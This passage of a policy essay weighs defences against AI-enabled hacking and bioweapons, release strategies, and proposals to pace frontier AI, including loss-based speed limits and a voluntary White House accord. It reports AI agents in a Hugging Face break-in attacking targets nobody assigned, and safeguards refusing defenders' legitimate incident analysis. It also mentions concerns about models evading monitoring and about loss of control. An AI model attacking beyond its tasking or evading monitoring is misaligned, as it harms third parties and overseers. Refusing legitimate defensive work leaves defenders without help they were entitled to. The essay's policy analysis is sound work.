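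A scanning scheme that Anthropic announced in August still requires a person to approve every fix, according to The Next Web. Developers could relax that requirement as the tools improve, but other limits are harder to remove. A factory, for example, may be able to install an update only when it stops its machines for maintenance. Flaws in hardware are worse. Ee and Kraprayoon note that affected equipment can remain in service for decades.

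AI can speed up vaccine design, but design was already fast. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. An AI system that did this instantly would have saved two days out of almost 11 months. Testing the vaccine in people and manufacturing it took most of the rest. AI might help choose better candidates, plan trials and run factories, but an immune response still takes weeks to develop, and a large trial has to wait until enough people have been exposed to the disease.

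If AI research speeds up, people defending software can at least speed up along with the attackers. Building stockpiles, sequencing networks and vaccine factories would speed up much less, so governments have more reason to start on those first.

The table assumes work starts now. The times for biological defences and for hospitals and utilities are rough estimates, and "partly" means a useful share would be ready in time.

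| Defence | Time to build | Current state | Six months | Two years | Five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency fix for one widely used program | Days to weeks | Worked well enough for PHP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing serious flaws in a large company's own software | Weeks to months | Over 10,000 found in Glasswing's first weeks; most partners don't say how many they fixed | Partly | Yes | Yes |
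| Fixing open-source flaws already reported | Up to four years at the current pace | 629 of 5,087 fixed | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Securing hospitals and utilities | Two to five years or more | Early programmes; too few specialists | No | Partly | Partly |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders in the US | One to two years | Some companies screen; needs a law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Early detection of new pathogens | One to two years | Sampling networks exist; need money and broader sequencing | No | Yes | Yes |
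| Respirators for essential workers | One to two years | Reserve exists; needs steady funding and factory capacity | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Air cleaning in public buildings | Five years or more | Needs large trials, new standards and installation | No | No | Partly |
| Ability to produce a vaccine in 100 days | Five years or more | Covid-19 took almost 11 months; needs factories, trials and agreed rules | No | No | Partly |

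## Ways to lengthen the window, and what they cost

If the leading AI companies slowed down together, they could probably delay a new hacking capability by only four to seven months, because open-weight developers would reach it by then. It is also hard to keep a capability from spreading for long once it exists. Both approaches can still add useful months, but they protect against different dangers.

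Staged release, protecting model weights from theft, and limiting their publication all extend the diffusion lag, D − A. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, delays A. The table uses invented figures, in months, to compare these measures.

| Case | Appears (A) | Attackers have it (D) | Window if people foresee it at month 0 | Window if people notice it only at A |
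| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody acts | 12 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| It spreads six months later | 12 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Every developer reaches it six months later | 18 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Only the leaders reach it later, by four months | 16 | 18 | 18 | 2 |

Slower spread helps whether or not anyone foresaw the capability. A one-off delay for every developer helps only against a danger people have already foreseen, because otherwise the warning is delayed too. A continued slowdown would also lengthen the diffusion lag, because followers would take longer to catch up. New hacking capabilities have tended to arrive without warning, so slower spread is probably the better protection against them. Only pacing helps against loss of control, since that danger can begin at A.

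In the last row, only the leaders slow down. Attackers still get the capability at month 18, but defenders now have it for only two months before then, instead of six.

### Slowing the spread

Staged release means giving people access to a model in steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the largest version's weights 264 days after announcing the model, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). Moonshot waited 11 days after announcing Kimi K3 in 2026 to publish its weights. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had their weights published on the day they were announced.

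Better security delays theft, but attackers have other routes to a model, and Commey shows how these combine. Suppose an attacker would wait 6 months on average for a good enough open-weight model and 24 months for a chance to steal one. If the routes are independent and each one's chance of opening stays constant over time, their rates of 2 and 0.5 a year add up to 2.5 a year, so the average wait for the first to open is 4.8 months. Perfect security would lengthen that wait to 6 months, while withholding open-weight models instead would lengthen it to 24. Security matters more against an intelligence service, for which theft may be the quicker route.

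Limiting the publication of model weights now depends mostly on Chinese companies. In December, Raschka estimated that Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so restraint by American developers alone would add almost no time. American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but Commey points out that they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. China's government has also promoted international open-source communities since 2025.

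### The dispute over denying access for good

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang want governments to keep models capable of catastrophic misuse away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. Toner says their strategy relies on tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks.

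Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but thinks efforts to keep people from getting a given AI capability would eventually fail because the capability keeps getting cheaper to copy.

A policy aimed at the most advanced AI can concentrate on the few companies able to build the largest computing clusters. But stopping people from using AI to hack a power grid means restricting a fixed level of capability, which takes fewer chips to reach each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more invasive and less effective.

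Developers already keep new frontier models private for a while before open equivalents appear, and Toner would like that gap to be longer so that defenders can use it. Many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, say they want something similar, such as a delay of a year or two before open release. Some of them worry more about AI taking control than about terrorists, but think terrorism is a more respectable reason to give.

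Toner is probably right that governments can't keep dangerous AI capabilities out of people's hands permanently. Capabilities that need a data centre today may run on home computers within a year or two, and few governments could or should monitor every gaming PC. But this doesn't show that adaptation will work. Toner concedes that our chances look poor if several new threats arrive within a few years, and some biological defences take five years or more to build. Governments may do better to put lasting controls on physical materials such as synthetic DNA, which people can't download however much algorithms improve.

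### Who waits longer when a developer withholds a model

Withholding a model delays attackers and defenders alike, and Commey's mathematical model asks which group it delays more. Skilled attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. So can defenders, though many have little money or time. Opportunistic attackers mostly cannot, and depend on easy public access. The main variables are:

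- λ_S and λ_D, the yearly rates at which skilled attackers and defenders find a good enough substitute, so that the average wait is 1/λ years
- ρ, the discount rate, which makes access next year count for less than access today
- q, how useful the model is to a group
- μ, the yearly rate at which chosen defenders turn early access into working protection
- τ, the length of their head start, in years

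While the developer withholds the model, the discounted time that a group spends with a substitute is

access = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Discounted access rises with λ, so withholding gives skilled attackers more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Commey's illustrative values are λ_S = 0.95 for attackers, λ_D = 0.70 for defenders and ρ = 0.35. With these values, attackers wait about 13 months and defenders about 17, and attackers get roughly two more months of discounted access than defenders.

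That result alone doesn't favour release. Compared with withholding, immediate release raises a group's expected capability after t years by

gain = q × e^(−λt)

With the same rates and q set to 1 for everyone, release adds 0.50 for defenders after a year, 0.39 for skilled attackers, and nearly 1 for opportunistic attackers, who had no other way to get the capability. If the model is far more useful for attack than for defense, release can help skilled attackers more than defenders, even when attackers find substitutes faster.

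A head start works only if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Suppose attackers wait five months on average and the head start lasts seven months, about as long as Project Glasswing's. A software company that needs two months on average to protect its products would have a 71% chance of finishing in time, and a hospital that needs two years would have a 14% chance. Both figures are probably too low, because the formula allows attackers to find a substitute at any moment, but open-weight models have usually taken at least four months to catch up.

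Commey then scores four release policies by their total benefits minus harms, first with the illustrative values and then with 2,048 other combinations.

| Policy | Score with illustrative values | Share of combinations in which it is best | Tends to be best when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early access for chosen defenders, then open release | −1.067 | 31.3% | Misuse is fairly high, but wide access still helps defence |
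| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Misuse is moderate and skilled attackers find substitutes quickly |
| Access only through the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% | Misuse is severe and skilled attackers find substitutes slowly |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | Misuse is very low |

Commey chose the values to illustrate the argument, so these shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. Access only through the developer is best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of values, and in 32.3% with a wider range. Nobody has measured λ_S or λ_D. The lag of open-weight models isn't a substitute for either, because it doesn't account for theft or for how long a hospital takes to put a model to use.

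The model is more useful as a list of what to find out before withholding something. Under the model, the case for withholding also looks considerably stronger in biology than in hacking. Skilled hackers can already get good substitutes, and thousands of organisations need help finding flaws in their own software. In biology, novices have few other sources of expert help, and the slowest defences depend more on factories and clinical trials than on chatbots.

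Even defenders with access to a hosted model may have their requests refused. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Nobody has measured how often safeguards block defenders, but Commey suggests that hospitals and utilities arrange emergency access or keep a vetted model of their own.

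### From the employees' letter to a plan for pacing

Support for pacing grew quickly inside the AI companies in 2026. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (reported in Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter now has 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

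The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down but did not say that companies should slow down yet. They worried that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

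In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

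Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination would raise legal problems and need government support.
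3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it is safe. Amodei rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

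### Limits based on pretraining loss

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text). Developers would set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

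One attraction of using loss is that it has stayed informative while many benchmarks have become too easy. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. Loss is hard to compare between companies, is remote from practical tests of danger, and misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

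On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

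Loss is also easy to manipulate. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that a company could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have a worse loss but could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan's third concern is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore encourage training that makes models harder to trust.

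Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would slow if models' loss were not allowed to fall below a set level. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behave the same way, a capability 12 months away would take about 23 months to arrive, or 16 to 34 months across the confidence interval. The true delay would probably be shorter, because companies would move people and computing power into unrestricted kinds of training.

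Kaplan wants to track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also think a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other pacing proposals. A limit on loss seems worth having as one measure among several, and Kaplan still considers loss a far better measure than total training compute.

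### What companies have agreed to

No agreement yet limits how fast any company may advance. The closest thing to a common commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). It calls for companies to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new legal requirements.

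| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it limit the pace? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September; voluntary | No |
| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic | Work has begun; voluntary | No, but they could check a limit |
| US–China hotline for AI incidents | The White House has taken steps to set it up | No |
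| Common limits on pretraining loss | Pachocki's proposal | Yes, if companies adopted them |
| Speed limits in US law | Amodei's outline | Yes, if Congress passed them |
| Limits on computing power for AI research | California's SB 27, a bill | Yes, if it passed and the state used the power |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

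### Objections to slowing down

Rivals may not slow down. Amodei hopes that pacing could gain a year or two for safety work, but open-weight developers, mostly Chinese, are only four to seven months behind in hacking ability, so American companies could not gain a full year unless something also held back their rivals. Amodei would combine talks with China with continued limits on chip exports, which could be hard to negotiate. Toner thinks chip controls are much more realistic for limiting who can train frontier models than for stopping terrorists. Toner also thinks features built into chips might one day help verify an agreement with China. A slowdown among the leaders would also slow any followers who train on the leaders' outputs, though nobody knows by how much.

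A one-year slowdown in AI could also mean another year of deaths from diseases it would have helped cure. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The harm would be smaller where clinical trials determine how soon a cure arrives, and people could keep using existing models in the meantime. But the harm grows with the length of the delay, so it is a stronger argument against an indefinite pause than against a few extra months of testing.

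Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who would be in charge of a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that the leaders designed could protect their lead. Commey notes that restricting access protects a developer's revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, and that companies that publish weights can profit while others suffer the harm from misuse. These are good reasons to have governments and independent evaluators set and check the limits, but they don't show that the danger is invented. OpenAI gave competitors useful information when it published its loss data.

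A limit might also hide progress instead of stopping it. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's concern, notes that companies could spend the delay finding better ways to train models. When the limit ended, they could make several months' progress at once, giving testers less warning of a dangerous capability. Evaluators inside the companies could watch for this, and measuring how much AI speeds up research could also help reveal it. Patel has proposed that companies release a model publicly before using it in their own AI research, which would close the gap between internal and public models. Mowshowitz fears that this would create perverse incentives. It would certainly give companies a reason to release dangerous models sooner, which would shorten the diffusion lag.

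Finally, people may waste the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but says today's models give researchers plenty to study. In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith names three things that help keep AI development safe: better safety methods, the ability to evaluate risks, and capability restraint. Restraint can give people time to work on the other two. Defending against misuse also takes time at each stage, because testers have to recognise a danger before governments can choose a defence, and someone then has to build it.

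Pachocki's proposal deals with part of this problem by ending each limit at a milestone instead of on a date. Companies under pressure could still declare a milestone met too early, so outsiders would have to judge whether it had been met. Commey similarly wants developers to tie defenders' head starts to results, such as tested patches and protected systems. For biological defences, an extra year might be enough to finish compulsory DNA screening or a useful reserve of respirators, if the work starts now. The 100-day vaccine goal would still be years away.
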